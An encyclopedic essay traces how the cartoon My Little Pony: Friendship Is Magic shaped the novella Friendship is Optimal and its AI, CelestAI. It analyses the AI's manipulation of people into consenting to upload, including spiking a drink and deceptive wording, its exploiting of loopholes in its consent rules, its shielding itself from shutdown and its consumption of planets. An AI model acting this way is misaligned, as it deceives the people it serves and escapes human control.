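# My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic as the source for Friendship is Optimal

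## The series and the story built on it

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science fiction novella that the pseudonymous writer Iceman published online in November 2012. It borrows its setting from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated television series for young girls that the toy company Hasbro launched in 2010. In the novella, a game studio builds an artificial intelligence to run an online game based on the series, gives it the looks and manner of the series' ruler, Princess Celestia, and sets it a single goal. The AI, CelestAI, pursues that goal so thoroughly that eventually no people remain on Earth, and later the planet itself is gone. Iceman wrote for LessWrong, a discussion site whose members debated what a machine far more intelligent than its makers would do. Readers can follow the plot without having seen the cartoon.

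### The series

Hasbro has sold My Little Pony toys, small horses in bright colours, since the 1980s, and the first regular cartoon series about them ran from 1986 to 1987. *Friendship Is Magic* belongs to the fourth version of the line. After the 2007 *Transformers* film lifted sales of the Transformers toys, Hasbro wanted to rework its pony brand to sell to a new generation of girls. Lauren Faust, an animator who had worked on *The Powerpuff Girls*, pitched the company her own property, Galaxy Girls. Lisa Licht of Hasbro Studios was not interested in it, but she showed Faust a pony special from 2006 and asked for ideas on where to take the brand.

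Faust had loved the toys as a child but thought little of the cartoons. She complained that their characters "just had endless tea parties, giggled over nothing" and beat villains by sharing with them or crying. She wrote a first treatment in 2008. The fuller plan is in Hasbro's *My Little Pony The Animated Series Show Bible* (2009), an internal guide to the world and characters for the people making the series. Its introduction, written in the first person and presumably by Faust, starts from the question of why some childhood stories stay with people for life. It answers that "these brands are worlds", citing Narnia, *The Lord of the Rings* and Harry Potter as vast settings with a logic and structure that make them believable. Hasbro had already taken this approach with Transformers and G.I. Joe. Girls' properties had mostly been given vague, generic settings, perhaps because a gentler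 tone seemed to leave no room for anything more. Faust proposed giving the ponies the same kind of history, mythology and even "alternate logic and physics", and changing only the purpose, so that the world would support friendship, laughter and lighter adventure.

The premise is already there too. A studious unicorn, Twilight Twinkle, has grown up at the royal court in the land of Equestria and considers friends an unnecessary distraction. The Queen sends her to the village of Ponyville to learn about the Magic of Friendship, and Twilight reports each insight in a letter. The finished series kept nearly all of this but renamed the heroine Twilight Sparkle and made the Queen into Princess Celestia. In Ponyville, Twilight and her dragon assistant Spike make friends with five other ponies, Applejack, Rarity, Fluttershy, Rainbow Dash and Pinkie Pie. The six find out that each of them stands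 for a different side of friendship, and the episodes deal with both quarrels among them and threats to all of Equestria.

The show bible needs some care as evidence. It is a working document, titled *My Little Pony Adventures*, in which the village is sometimes called Ponyville and sometimes Fillydelphia. Its cover marks it confidential, and it is public only through a leak, according to *MLP*, a long review of the series and its fandom that quotes from it. It is good evidence of what the makers intended, but not of what Iceman read. The target audience was girls aged 3 to 11, with two secondary groups: boys, who were expected to mock the programme but watch it anyway, and mothers who remembered the toys. The series went on to attract bronies, adult and teenage fans who were often male, an audience that Hasbro "more or less blundered into", according to *MLP*.

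The first episode aired on the American channel The Hub on 10 October 2010, and the last aired on 12 October 2019, after nine seasons and 221 episodes. Faust stepped down as executive producer after the first season and left the series after the second.

### The plot

The story starts in mid-2011, in a world like the real one except that AI research is some decades more advanced. Hasbro has noticed the show's unexpected adult audience and wants to sell it something. According to the *Friendship is Optimal* page on TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues storytelling devices, the company commissions an official online game, Equestria Online, from Hofvarpnir Studios. The studio's earlier game, *The Fall of Asgard*, was a shooter, and the Hasbro executive pitches the new one as a novelty because it is about something other than killing everything in sight. TV Tropes contributors point out that Hófvarpnir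 is a magical horse in Norse myth, so the studio's name happens to fit both its Norse game and its pony game, the only two it ever made.

Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading AI researchers and loved My Little Pony as a child. She also takes the job because she fears that a badly designed AI will eventually destroy humanity, and she wants to get a safe one running first. Loki, the AI she built for *The Fall of Asgard*, had begun to show signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down.

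The blurb to Iceman's *Friendship is Optimal* (2012) gives the one basic drive of its AI, CelestAI, as "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies", and promises that the process "will be completely consensual". "Values" here means whatever a person cares about, such as pleasure, love or a hard-won skill. Iceman's announcement of the story on LessWrong used the phrase "satisfy human values" instead, and CelestAI's catchphrase in the story doesn't specify whose values. The difference matters because Hanna has to write a definition of "human" into the program, and by the last pages that definition determines which living things in the universe survive.

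CelestAI is also bound by some restrictions that are separate from its directive. It may not copy a person's mind into the game, or alter a mind, unless the person agrees in speech or writing, and it may not coerce anyone into agreeing. Under Hanna's definitions, consent does not have to be informed, or even sober, and arranging a person's circumstances until they want to say yes does not count as coercion.

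Iceman shows the results mainly through two men. David is lonely and unlucky with women. His friend James doubts that a licensed game developed so quickly can be any good, but David plays it, stands up for a pony called Butterscotch when others bully her, and falls for her. Meanwhile, CelestAI has invented uploading, also called emigrating, which copies a human mind into the simulated Equestria and destroys the body. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill, but David is not, so CelestAI appeals to his loneliness. It gives him a short lecture on college dating and tells him that people have lied to him all his life about what girls want. He agrees to upload and wakes up as a unicorn named Light Sparks. CelestAI then gives Butterscotch a full mind of her own and edits her past, removing, among other things, the constant bullying that first brought the couple together.

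Lars, Hanna's colleague at Hofvarpnir, is harder to persuade. He finds ponies girlish and objects to the uploading deal that CelestAI negotiates, but he goes along with it for the money and the chance to claim the idea as his own. The money then loses its use as the people he might have spent it on leave for Equestria. At an Equestria Experience center, where customers visit the game and upload, an enraged restaurant owner who has been left behind smashes a statue with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan. Lars gets drunk at a center on a single virtual beer, and the story strongly implies that CelestAI has put real alcohol into his blood. He consents to upload while drunk. He spends a miserable first month as the pony Hoppy Times, then asks CelestAI to alter his brain so that he will enjoy being a pony. Afterwards he demands to know why CelestAI didn't just arrange for him to want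 the change, and it stares at him until he realizes that it did.

That exchange shows why the consent rule offers little protection. If a machine can predict which circumstances will make someone say yes, requiring consent only changes how the machine gets what it is after. TV Tropes describes the machine manipulating people through exact wording even when it has to tell the truth.

Hanna uploads as well and takes the part of Princess Luna, Princess Celestia's sister. To prevent rivals, CelestAI breaks into websites to delete copies of Hanna's research and persuades programmers who understand it to emigrate. It also terminates competing AIs, including one that a depressed programmer had made by accident and that was about to release a plague to stretch every human face into a smile. As people on Earth leave necessary but unrewarding jobs for Equestria, life gets worse for those who remain,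 and more of them leave. Within a few decades only one man is left, and he dies without CelestAI ever persuading him to emigrate.

CelestAI then takes the planet apart and rebuilds it as computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, to give Equestria more computing power. It sends probes to other stars and later to other galaxies, which is slow because nothing in the story travels faster than light. One alien species fits the definition of "human" in CelestAI's program, though most people would never call it human, and CelestAI brings it into Equestria. Other species do not fit, so CelestAI uses them and their planets as raw material. At the end of the story, it intends to harvest all the matter in the universe.

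### A superintelligence with a fixed goal

The story's ending follows from CelestAI's directive, and CelestAI never rebels or malfunctions. The reasoning behind the ending was widely accepted on LessWrong in 2012.

Its members would have called CelestAI an optimizer. In the usage of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site, that means a process that steers the future towards outcomes ranking high on some scale. A superintelligence is an optimizer that outdoes human beings at more or less everything, from engineering to small talk. The scale is its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)*. To choose between actions, the machine takes each action *a*, multiplies the value of every outcome by the chance that *a* leads to it, and adds up the results:

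EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U(o)*

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. For CelestAI, *U* would be something like the combined satisfaction, through friendship and ponies, of every mind that counts as human. The consent restrictions rule out certain actions before the totals are calculated, and the machine chooses the best of those that remain.

Greater intelligence improves the estimates of P in this formula but does not change *U*. A machine considering a new goal would judge it by its current one, and by that measure a future self with other aims nearly always looks like a loss. CelestAI can therefore understand human morality in detail without being moved by it. There is also no point at which the sum is large enough for CelestAI to stop. More matter allows more computing, which satisfies more minds for longer, so an unused planet is a waste. Anything that *U* does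 not include counts only as material. The standard illustration on LessWrong was a machine that makes paperclips and eventually turns everyone into them. CelestAI has a far better goal, but it too uses the unlucky aliens as material.

This part of the story is closest to what LessWrong called the fragility of value, the thesis that a goal which leaves out one piece of what people care about may lose almost all of it. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different things people fear from AI, describes the thesis as a race between machines that preserve what we find interesting and machines that "just optimize one boring thing forever". CelestAI fits neither description neatly. Life in its Equestria is varied, sociable and often delightful, and the same essay describes the novella as heaven and hell in one narrative.

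The plot also follows Yudkowsky's view in his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the intelligence explosion. This is the idea that an AI able to improve AI designs would improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and soon leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many competing sources, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest. In Iceman's story, one program gets ahead and then prevents a second from ever emerging.

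Iceman has since withdrawn the story as a forecast. According to *Varieties of Doom*, he argues that large language models work "nothing like" CelestAI because they learn human values from text and lack the kind of utility functions that Yudkowsky's theories predicted. The essay calls this retraction premature. The dispute concerns whether anyone is likely to build a CelestAI and does not affect the question the novella explores, which is what such a machine would do.

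### Publication, and what had aired by then

Iceman shared a draft with LessWrong as an online document, and readers there helped to edit it. One of them, Steven Bukal, suggested also testing it on bronies from outside the site to find out which ideas needed more explanation. The early readers seem to have known the theory too well to notice the gaps themselves. On 13 November 2012 Iceman submitted the story to FIMFiction, the largest archive of *Friendship Is Magic* fan fiction, which holds more than 150,000 stories according to the encyclopedia article *My Little Pony*. It passed moderation and went up the next day, and the chapters followed in batches.

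*Friendship is Optimal* is short, at 123 pages as an e-book. Iceman had given other writers permission to set stories in its world, now known as the Optimalverse. A small fan press later wanted to publish the novella. *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021), the press's announcement, explains that it could not be printed by itself because it fell short of the press's 50,000-word minimum. The press and Iceman settled on *Badge Granted*, an anthology of about a quarter of a million words, with fifteen works by fifteen authors and a preface by Iceman.

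When *Friendship is Optimal* was released on 14 November 2012, viewers had seen 54 of the series' eventual 221 episodes: the first two seasons and the opening of the third. The third season had started only four days earlier, after readers had already gone through Iceman's draft. The fourth did not begin until 23 November 2013, according to the *Princess Twilight Sparkle* page of the My Little Pony Friendship is Magic Wiki. The Equestria that Iceman knew was therefore mostly the one made while Faust was still involved. Its heroine, Twilight Sparkle, was still a unicorn and a pupil; she becomes an alicorn, a pony with both horn and wings, at the end of the third season, in February 2013. Canon, meaning what the official series establishes as opposed to what fans add, kept growing for seven years after the story was finished, so Iceman cannot have drawn on the later episodes, even where they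 resemble the story.

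## How Princess Celestia became CelestAI

In Hasbro's show bible, the ruler of Equestria is Queen Celestia. She alone moves the sun and the moon, so the other ponies depend on her for their lives. She is wise and kind, and was meant to appear rarely. She lives in the capital, Canterlot, and mostly communicates with Twilight in writing. She might ask Twilight to deliver a message or go on a diplomatic mission to "stubborn dragons" whose behaviour is harming the country.

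Hasbro changed Celestia from a queen to a princess because it thought that girls assume queens are evil and princesses are good, and that customers prefer the youth a princess suggests. Its executives also expected princess toys to sell better. Little changed besides her title. Kevin Fletcher, a media scholar, observes that Celestia is mature, strong-willed and confident, and governs more like a queen than a passive princess. The title also suited Iceman's story, in which a machine ends up running everyone's life, because the same association of princesses with goodness makes the machine sound less alarming.

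### What the AI keeps

Princess Celestia raises the sun. For a thousand years she also moved the moon, because she had banished her younger sister, Princess Luna, who used to move it. As an alicorn, Celestia combines the gifts of all three ordinary kinds of pony. But her power has limits. In the first two episodes, Luna returns as the villain Nightmare Moon, captures Celestia and brings endless night to Equestria, and Twilight and her new friends have to defeat her.

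Inside the simulated Equestria, CelestAI has this power without the limits, because Equestria is a program it runs. It controls daylight, and it can also make time in any part of Equestria run faster or slower by assigning that part more or less computing power. According to TV Tropes, it also cuts pregnancy to three painless months and ignores ordinary geometry, so that David reaches an apartment high above the ground by a short flight of stairs and a level hallway. Outside the simulation, it has to rely on engineering. Hanna dreams of it working out some basic physical law and instantly becoming omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking. Her dream alludes to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an earlier novel about an all-powerful AI. CelestAI also has to consume planets, whereas Princess Celestia's magic has no stated fuel.

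Princess Celestia has ruled for more than a thousand years, and she chose Twilight as a pupil when Twilight was still a filly. CelestAI is new when the story opens, but it has her patience because it doesn't expect to die. It can wait for its slow probes because it already has enough computing power to run Equestria. It also thinks far faster than any human, so it has plenty of time to plan its next remark while someone is still talking. In the series, a long life sets the ruler apart from her subjects, whereas CelestAI gives one to everyone who uploads. It lets a person die only if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

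Ponies bow to Princess Celestia and use her name in place of God's, as in "Oh my Celestia!" They treat her as nearly divine, though she has a sense of humour about it. Iceman turns this reverence into trust, which is more useful to a machine that needs people's consent. CelestAI rarely tells an outright lie, since anyone who caught it lying might stop believing it. Instead, it gets its way by choosing its words carefully and leaving things out. When people press it on whether its kindness is only a means to an end, it insists that its friendship is real even though it serves a purpose.

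The princess teaches mainly through assignments and letters, and from the second-season episode "Lesson Zero" onward, Twilight's friends write to her as well. CelestAI also asks for feedback, stepping out of character to ask players what they think of the game. It later uses the same direct manner to persuade them to upload. Unlike the princess, it teaches with points. When David helps the bullied Butterscotch, his character's kindness goes up by two, and ponies who like badges can earn them for almost everything. The points can't be exchanged for anything, but they motivate players because people enjoy watching a number rise, which makes this method closer to training than to the teaching Twilight gets.

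Princess Celestia's most useful trait for Iceman is her habit of arranging things so that a pupil finds out for herself. In the show bible, the Queen sees extraordinary potential in Twilight that will develop only under "the right conditions", and Twilight doesn't know this. In the first two episodes, Twilight warns her teacher that Nightmare Moon is about to return, but the princess seems to dismiss the warning and sends her to Ponyville to check on a festival and make some friends. Afterwards, the princess admits that she had seen the signs herself. She knew that Twilight could defeat Nightmare Moon, but only once Twilight had friends.

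CelestAI does this to everyone. Bukal, who read the draft, liked how the story shows that people will probably leave even a casual talk with a superintelligence in the state of mind it wanted. Most of CelestAI's plans work however people respond, and it often lets them believe they are winning. Bukal also foresaw that readers new to the subject would wonder why Lars, or anyone else, never tries to shut it down. He assumed that CelestAI had made itself safe from human technology before doing anything people might object to. Princess Celestia took a real risk with Twilight, who could have failed, and then explained what she had done, whereas CelestAI takes few such risks and seldom explains itself unless asked.

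### What the AI lacks

In the show, Princess Celestia keeps her distance apart from occasional visits to Ponyville, whereas CelestAI is available to everybody at once. It gives players their pony names and runs every character that no human is playing, which many players don't realize at first. Later, to Hanna's surprise, it becomes the lover of a large part of the uploaded population, wherever people want that. Bukal thought Iceman could show CelestAI adapting more sharply to each person, even contradicting itself between conversations.

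CelestAI also passes no moral judgment and doesn't expect people to improve, whereas Princess Celestia banished her own sister and expects her pupil to become a better friend over time. CelestAI lets people who want to go on fighting and killing do so, because that satisfies their values. It even claims that its actions would not count as unethical by human standards, without specifying whose.

CelestAI sometimes has to remind people that it looks like a pony but does not think like one, or like a human. The pony is an interface that makes the machine bearable to talk to. In the series, Princess Celestia really is the pony she appears to be.

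The greatest difference is in whom the two rulers care about. The Queen of the show bible sends a diplomat when neighbours who are not ponies, such as those dragons, cause trouble. CelestAI would use the same dragons as raw material unless they met its definition of a human, which seems to depend on the structure of the brain. The definition accepts an alien species that has six limbs and lives in a distant galaxy. It also covers the ponies CelestAI creates, such as Butterscotch, who began as a character in a game, and Iceman has said that CelestAI gives them the same value as humans. It leaves out every animal on Earth and several alien civilizations because Hanna didn't think of them when she wrote the restrictions.

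### Lars and the consent rule

CelestAI needs people's consent to upload them, a restriction with no real counterpart in the series, where Princess Celestia can give orders. Iceman tests this rule on Lars, who is very unwilling to upload. As a Hofvarpnir employee, Lars has some extra protection, because CelestAI says it can tell the studio's staff only what it believes to be true. When he objects that manipulating people into uploading amounts to forcing them, CelestAI relies on Hanna's definition of coercion, which allows it to put people "in a situation where, by their own choices," they become more likely to upload.

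It then does this to Lars. The emigrants whose departure makes his money useless have each agreed to go. At one point CelestAI forces him to come to an Equestria Experience center for a talk, which is allowed because the ban covers only coercing anyone to upload. His drunken yes at a center satisfies Hanna's definition of consent, though most legal and ethical systems would treat it as invalid.

The alcohol is the hardest step to reconcile with the ban on altering minds without permission. Lars agreed to a simulated drink but apparently received real alcohol directly into his blood. The rule allows this only if "altering" means editing the mind directly and excludes anything that affects it through the body. A programmer could easily write the definition that way without noticing the gap.

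Still, the rule forbids some things. CelestAI never uploads the last man on Earth against his will, though it is about to take the whole planet apart. The rule also explains why Lars has such a bad first month. Consent to uploading covers the mental changes that let new arrivals move their pony bodies at once, know the right social gestures and find other ponies attractive. Making Lars enjoy life as a pony requires separate consent, which he would have refused at the start, so CelestAI lets him be miserable until he asks for the change.

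Twilight's story has much the same outline. Her ruler sent her to live among ponies she had no wish to befriend and waited, and she did befriend them. But living in Ponyville changed Twilight's mind, while Lars's month only got him to authorize CelestAI to change his.

After that, Lars spends most of his time drinking and having sex, and two LessWrong readers disagreed about whether CelestAI had let him down. The critic argued that CelestAI satisfies people's preferences but neglects to make them stronger, and that Lars could have had a much fuller life. The defender replied that a man can prefer his life as it is and want to keep that preference, and that nobody has a duty to be endlessly improvable. The defender cared about the method, and thought a machine may change someone's mind with new facts, with arguments, or by pointing out that two of their preferences clash, but may not exploit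 a flaw in the brain, for instance by humming a tune that happens to overwrite a preference.

The critic doubted that anyone could enforce this distinction, because no human mind is fully consistent and a superintelligence can always find an inconsistency to exploit, moving a person one small, reasonable step at a time. Forbidding it from "hacking" people would require defining hacking more precisely than anyone knows how to. Lars's case supports the critic. Spiking his drink clearly fails the defender's test, but leaving him for a month to find out for himself that he hates being a pony probably passes, and that month led him to give CelestAI permission to edit his brain.

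### Hanna as Princess Luna

Most people who upload become earth ponies, unicorns or pegasi, but Hanna becomes an alicorn and takes the role of Princess Luna. In the series, Luna ruled beside her older sister, Celestia, until she grew jealous and became Nightmare Moon. When Nightmare Moon returned, she was the one pony Celestia could not handle alone. Hanna could also once have stopped CelestAI, since she wrote its goal and restrictions. By the time she becomes Luna, the goal is fixed, and her title gives her no power to change it.

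The family relationship is odd because Hanna is closer to being CelestAI's mother than her sister. The story also strongly implies that the two have sex, which it describes as satisfying Hanna's values. Nightmare Moon's rebellion has no equivalent here. The story hints that Hanna foresaw most of what would happen and accepted it as the best outcome available before somebody built a worse machine. TV Tropes contributors are more critical of her, arguing that she was rich enough to build whatever AI she thought necessary but was in too much of a hurry to see that it didn't have to involve ponies.

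### How close the likeness is

One LessWrong commenter saw hardly any likeness, arguing that the novella leaves out the show's main cast and default setting, and that CelestAI has "very little overlap" with Princess Celestia except that both can control a sun. On this view, knowing the series doesn't help a reader much, and ponies are useful mainly because they are strange, which lets most people see a pony paradise as somebody else's wish come true.

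The commenter is right about motives. Princess Celestia loves her sister, her pupil and her country, and sometimes has to choose between them, while CelestAI has one goal and no such conflicts. Many of the traits they share are also not unique to Celestia. Dumbledore is another very old, much-loved teacher who quietly arranges a pupil's trials, and an AI modelled on him would also have been patient, trusted and manipulative. But few fictional rulers order their cleverest student to make friends for her own good and turn out to be right. CelestAI takes the same approach to the whole human race, and half of its directive comes from this part of Celestia's character. The likeness also matters to the characters, who nearly always call the machine Celestia or Princess Celestia. The name CelestAI occurs only once in the story, and readers adopted it to distinguish the two.

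Fans have also imagined versions of Princess Celestia who are much closer to CelestAI than the one on screen. "Trollestia" is their nickname for a version who teases her subjects for fun. A LessWrong member planned a story called *Friendship is Natural Philosophy*, in which the planet orbits the sun and the princess only pretends to raise the sun to keep her hold on power. In the LessWrong thread *need help with an mlp fanfiction with a transhumanist theme*, a commenter suggests a princess who rations immortality. She made Luna immortal first, but Luna grew tired of always coming second and rebelled. The princess then chose Twilight, who understands social life well enough to accept second place. In the fan story *The Thessalonica Legacy*, the princess's movements are "highly calculated", and she puts on a sweet, motherly voice to send her subjects out of the room.

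These readings are weak evidence of where Iceman got the idea. The immortality thread assumes that Twilight has become an alicorn, which happened on screen only after the novella came out, and *The Thessalonica Legacy* is undated. One dark version that certainly came before the novella is the Tumblr blog "Ask Princess Molestia", which started in 2011 and recast the princess as a sexual predator. The official dark versions came later. *Reflections*, a 2014 story in the licensed comics, has an evil Princess Celestia from a mirror world, and in the seventh-season episode *A Royal Problem*, she meets a wicked version of herself called Daybreaker in a dream.

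CelestAI's methods resemble those of the scheming Celestias that fans imagined, but those characters scheme to stay in power, while CelestAI wants power only to satisfy more values. Unlike Daybreaker, it is as kind to the people in its care as the princess is to her ponies.

### Succession

In the later seasons, Princess Celestia gradually prepares Twilight to rule, and in the finale Twilight takes over and both royal sisters retire. Those episodes came after the novella, but the idea that the pupil would overtake the teacher was already in the show bible. There, the Queen believes Twilight could become "the most magical pony in all of Equestria".

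CelestAI improves its subjects as well. It will greatly increase a person's intelligence or memory if that satisfies the person's values. But it has no reason to step down. It would count a successor with different aims as a loss, and one with the same aims would just be another CelestAI. It does create more CelestAIs, and sends them to other galaxies to start using the matter there.

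## Why Equestria suited a story about satisfying values

Princess Celestia raises the sun, but her subjects do most of the other work that nature does by itself on Earth. In Hasbro's show bible, pegasi gallop on the clouds to shake the rain loose, and flap their wings in great herds to make the wind. Earth ponies grow the plants. Unicorns read the stars to guide the other two. Together they bring in the spring so that baby animals can be born, and bring down the leaves in autumn so that the trees can grow new ones. All their holidays come from these duties. Ponies are amazed by the Ever Free Forest, beyond the meadows around Ponyville, where plants "grow entirely on their own".

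A simulation has no weather unless a program makes it, so CelestAI would have to manage nature in any world it ran. A newcomer to a simulated Kansas might be disturbed to learn that somebody decides when it rains, but a fan of the series would expect it because ponies control the weather in Equestria. The setting also suited the studio. According to TV Tropes, Hofvarpnir won the contract partly through its skill at procedural generation, in which a program produces parts of a game that people would otherwise make by hand.

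CelestAI removes the need for the ponies' work. In the series, that work can go wrong. Rainbow Dash's job is to clear the clouds so that sunlight can reach the crops, and she hides when other ponies nag her about it. CelestAI can let its ponies push clouds around, but no crop will fail unless CelestAI wants it to. The show bible describes the ponies' responsibility for nature as a source of some of their greatest joys. Someone who simply likes herding clouds would lose nothing in the simulation, but someone who likes being needed might, at least after learning that the rain would have come anyway.

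### Cutie marks

Ponies are born with blank flanks. A picture called a cutie mark appears there when a pony knows who she is and has found her place in life, and other ponies celebrate it much as people celebrate a bar mitzvah. The mark represents her character, passions and ambitions, so an adult pony in effect carries a short description of what would make her happy.

Equestria suits a story about a machine that has to satisfy values but has no list of them. Iceman's characters need different lives, so CelestAI can't work out the best life once and give it to everyone. Light Sparks, formerly David, likes working things out, so CelestAI leaves him to learn magic from scratch. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an Equestria Experience center and becomes a pegasus filly named Almond Tart. She probably needs safety more than anything, while Lars mostly wants drink and sex.

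In the series, though, a pony has to find her mark herself. Apple Bloom (Apple Seed in the show bible) tries many things and is bad at most of them. Her friend Scootaloo, a pegasus who can't fly, uses her wings to power a scooter. The show bible suggests that she may earn her mark once she accepts her limits and makes the most of her other talents.

CelestAI doesn't need any of this searching, because it knows each mind completely. It also gives perfect health to everyone who uploads. A Scootaloo who arrived in the simulated Equestria would presumably fly on her first day, and she might never discover her talent with the scooter. CelestAI could hide the answer and let her look for it, as it does with Light Sparks and his magic, but only if she valued the search.

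### Butterscotch and the friendship lesson

Twilight studies friendship as a subject. She dictates her letters about it to Spike, who burns them with his dragon breath, and the embers re-form into letters in the fireplace of Equestria's ruler.

The first-season episode "Call of the Cutie" has one of these lessons. Diamond Tiara, a rich filly, mocks Apple Bloom for her blank flank. Scootaloo and another filly, Sweetie Belle, who have no marks either, stand up for her, and the three become close friends. Twilight reports to Princess Celestia that the thing a pony fears will cost her friends may bring her the best ones.

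David's first lesson in Equestria Online looks similar. Another pony is harassing Butterscotch, who seems to have to either put up with it or fight back. David suggests that she block the bully instead and agrees to be her first friend, which earns him his two points of kindness. CelestAI hasn't yet given him a pony name, so Butterscotch learns that he is called "Unnamed Unicorn #14".

Princess Celestia had no part in Apple Bloom's troubles and might never have heard about them without the letter. She didn't invent Diamond Tiara or pick out the other two fillies. CelestAI made up Butterscotch's side of the conversation as David talked to her, and probably the bully's as well. Because CelestAI was there, it needs no letter from David. Instead, it tells him how he did, in points, and nobody explains what two more units of kindness amount to.

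Ponies in Ponyville also can't block each other, so Apple Bloom has to go on living in the same village as Diamond Tiara. In the fifth season, she and her friends finally earn their cutie marks by helping Diamond Tiara change, which they might not have done if they could have blocked her.

CelestAI uses the incident to study David as well as to teach him. It learns that he will defend a shy stranger and that he likes being needed, and it later makes the pony Butterscotch real for him. TV Tropes contributors compare her to Fluttershy, the timid pegasus among Twilight's friends. Fluttershy spends years overcoming her fears and eventually opens an animal refuge. CelestAI deals with Butterscotch's difficulties partly by rewriting her history so that she never had them.

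None of this makes David's kindness fake, and people can learn real skills from staged exercises, as pilots do in flight simulators. But some lessons are hard to stage. One, which Gwern Branwen draws from the series in *MLP*, is that friends don't need common interests. CelestAI could build David a friend who shares none of his interests, but it would have worked out beforehand that he would like her. Twilight had no such guarantee when she met five strangers in Ponyville.

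### Shards

After people upload, CelestAI designs their whole surroundings for them, as it designed Butterscotch. It divides Equestria into shards, each built around one person or a few, and fills them with ponies who suit the people at the centre. Light Sparks's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has closer to a hundred. Friends from Earth can still meet. David's friend James, now a pony called Dark Roast, keeps a coffee shop that sometimes connects to Light Sparks's shard.

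The series made a shard easier to imagine, since most of it takes place in a village of a few dozen families where everybody has a role, and a shard doesn't need to be much bigger. Shards may also explain why Twilight and her friends have no part in the story beyond things like the Pinkie Pie statue that the restaurant owner smashes. CelestAI would want David to have friends who suited him, as those five ponies suited Twilight.

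The ponies CelestAI designs are happy with their lives and willing to be friends or lovers of the person they were made for. A post on the Eldraeverse forum, a site for readers of the science fiction setting of that name, calls the idea of a superintelligence creating some minds to satisfy the values of others truly horrifying. CelestAI has to satisfy the designed ponies too, which partly answers this objection. Butterscotch really does want to be with Light Sparks. But CelestAI chose her wants and his company together, so her contentment is poor evidence that he was good for her.

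### A goal with a restriction on the means

CelestAI's directive sets a goal, "satisfy values," and limits the ways of reaching it to "through friendship and ponies." CelestAI keeps having to correct its own sentences by adding the second part, a running joke that also accurately shows how the program works.

Suppose *V(x)* is how well a possible life *x* satisfies a person's values, and *F* is the set of lives that involve both friendship and being a pony. CelestAI may choose only from *F*. The best life in a limited set can equal the best life overall, but can never beat it:

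max *V(x)* for *x* in *F* ≤ max *V(x)* for all *x*

The gap between the two sides is how much that person loses because of the toy licence. David may lose almost nothing. Lars loses a lot, and a contented hermit, such as Twilight before she moved to Ponyville, might lose even more.

CelestAI can't leave *F*, but it can close the gap by changing *V* if the person agrees. When it edits Lars so that he enjoys being a pony, life in *F* scores well by his new values, and the calculation leaves out what he would have chosen by his old ones. Because the machine may alter values, requiring it to satisfy them doesn't necessarily protect people from having its tastes imposed on them, and the restriction to *F* can slowly reshape them.

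How strict the restriction is depends on what counts as a pony. In a half-joking exchange on LessWrong, one commenter insisted that CelestAI would let people stay human because Hasbro's *Equestria Girls* films include humans. Another replied that true fans ignore those films. In Iceman's story, which is older than the films, everyone who uploads has to become a pony.

Viewers of the series might barely notice that "through friendship" is a restriction. In the second-season episode "Hearth's Warming Eve", three quarrelling pony tribes suffer a winter caused by windigos, spirits that feed on hatred, and the cold lifts only when the tribes make friends. In a world like that, anyone trying to satisfy people's values would probably start with friendship anyway.

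Equestria's pleasantness makes the error in CelestAI's goal hard to see. The makers of a machine that turned people into paperclips would quickly notice something wrong, but CelestAI's first results are happy players, then terminally ill people who go on living, then a girl who gets away from her mother. Each is a real improvement on what came before. The loss is visible only in comparison with a better life that CelestAI never offers, and the people best placed to complain may already have agreed to be changed. Some readers miss the problem too, and TV Tropes contributors report that they had to be told the story was meant as horror.

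Ponies also draw attention away from the worse mistake, which is Hanna's definition of "human". The forum post calls the novella a perfect example of getting only the tiniest bit wrong, and the clause about ponies is the obvious candidate. If Hanna had left that clause out, people would have kept their own bodies, but CelestAI would still have destroyed, for their sake, every alien civilization that didn't meet her definition.

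### What CelestAI changed in Equestria

CelestAI doesn't copy the series exactly. TV Tropes contributors say that some changes are practical and others reduce how much it has to alter people's minds. The second reason probably matters more than it sounds, because CelestAI needs permission to alter a mind but not to alter an object such as a vegetable. The table also includes other reasons. Where the contributors don't explain a change, it lists the reason that follows most naturally from the directive.

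| In the series | In CelestAI's Equestria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ponies live mainly on plants. | Ponies are vegetarian, but some plants taste of meat. | People who like meat can keep the taste for it. |
| Bits are money. | Bits are a score. | People work to make a number go up. |
| Ponies can die, as Applejack's parents did. | Dying means some pain and a trip to the hospital, and nobody ages. | The dead have no values left to satisfy. |
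| The setting is mostly fairy tale, with some modern touches. | All human art survives, apparently with whatever people need to play or view it. | People still care about it. |
| The body's less dignified functions stay off screen. | CelestAI removes the tedious ones but keeps eating and sex, and pregnancy happens only by choice. | Many people enjoy eating and sex, and can give those up too if they wish. |
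| Everyone shares one Equestria. | People live in separate shards. | A small world is easier to fit to one person. |

Friendship is Optimal changes how ponies earn bits. In the show, a pony earns them by selling something another pony wants. In the story, CelestAI awards them itself, apparently according to how satisfying it judges an experience to be. Light Sparks compares two of his awards and wonders whether an intellectual breakthrough really makes him four times as happy as particularly good sex. CelestAI can read his brain, so it may well know, but the awards no longer measure what he is worth to anyone else.

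### Work, competition and difficult neighbours

Branwen reads the series as a utopia that people would want to live in because it has growth, work and competition. Equestria's wealth doesn't come from magic. Several of the main characters have jobs or businesses, and they get better at them over the years. A pony's cutie mark points her to a talent, but she can be sure of it only when others are free to go elsewhere and come to her anyway. The Apple family can compare its fruit with that of the rival Pears, and Rainbow Dash can judge her flying by her records. Branwen considers this kind of evidence central to the series' appeal.

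Branwen's best example is Sugar Belle, a baker in a village whose leader has abolished differences in talent. Everyone there has to buy her awful muffins, so she cannot judge her baking by her sales. After the leader falls, Sugar Belle bakes what she likes against real competition and finds out that she is good. The fashion designer Rarity has the opposite problem. A publicity stunt brings her a flood of orders for one dress from customers who no longer notice whether it is well made, and the success nearly burns her out. Branwen compares that kind of success to a video game that only ever flashes "You Win".

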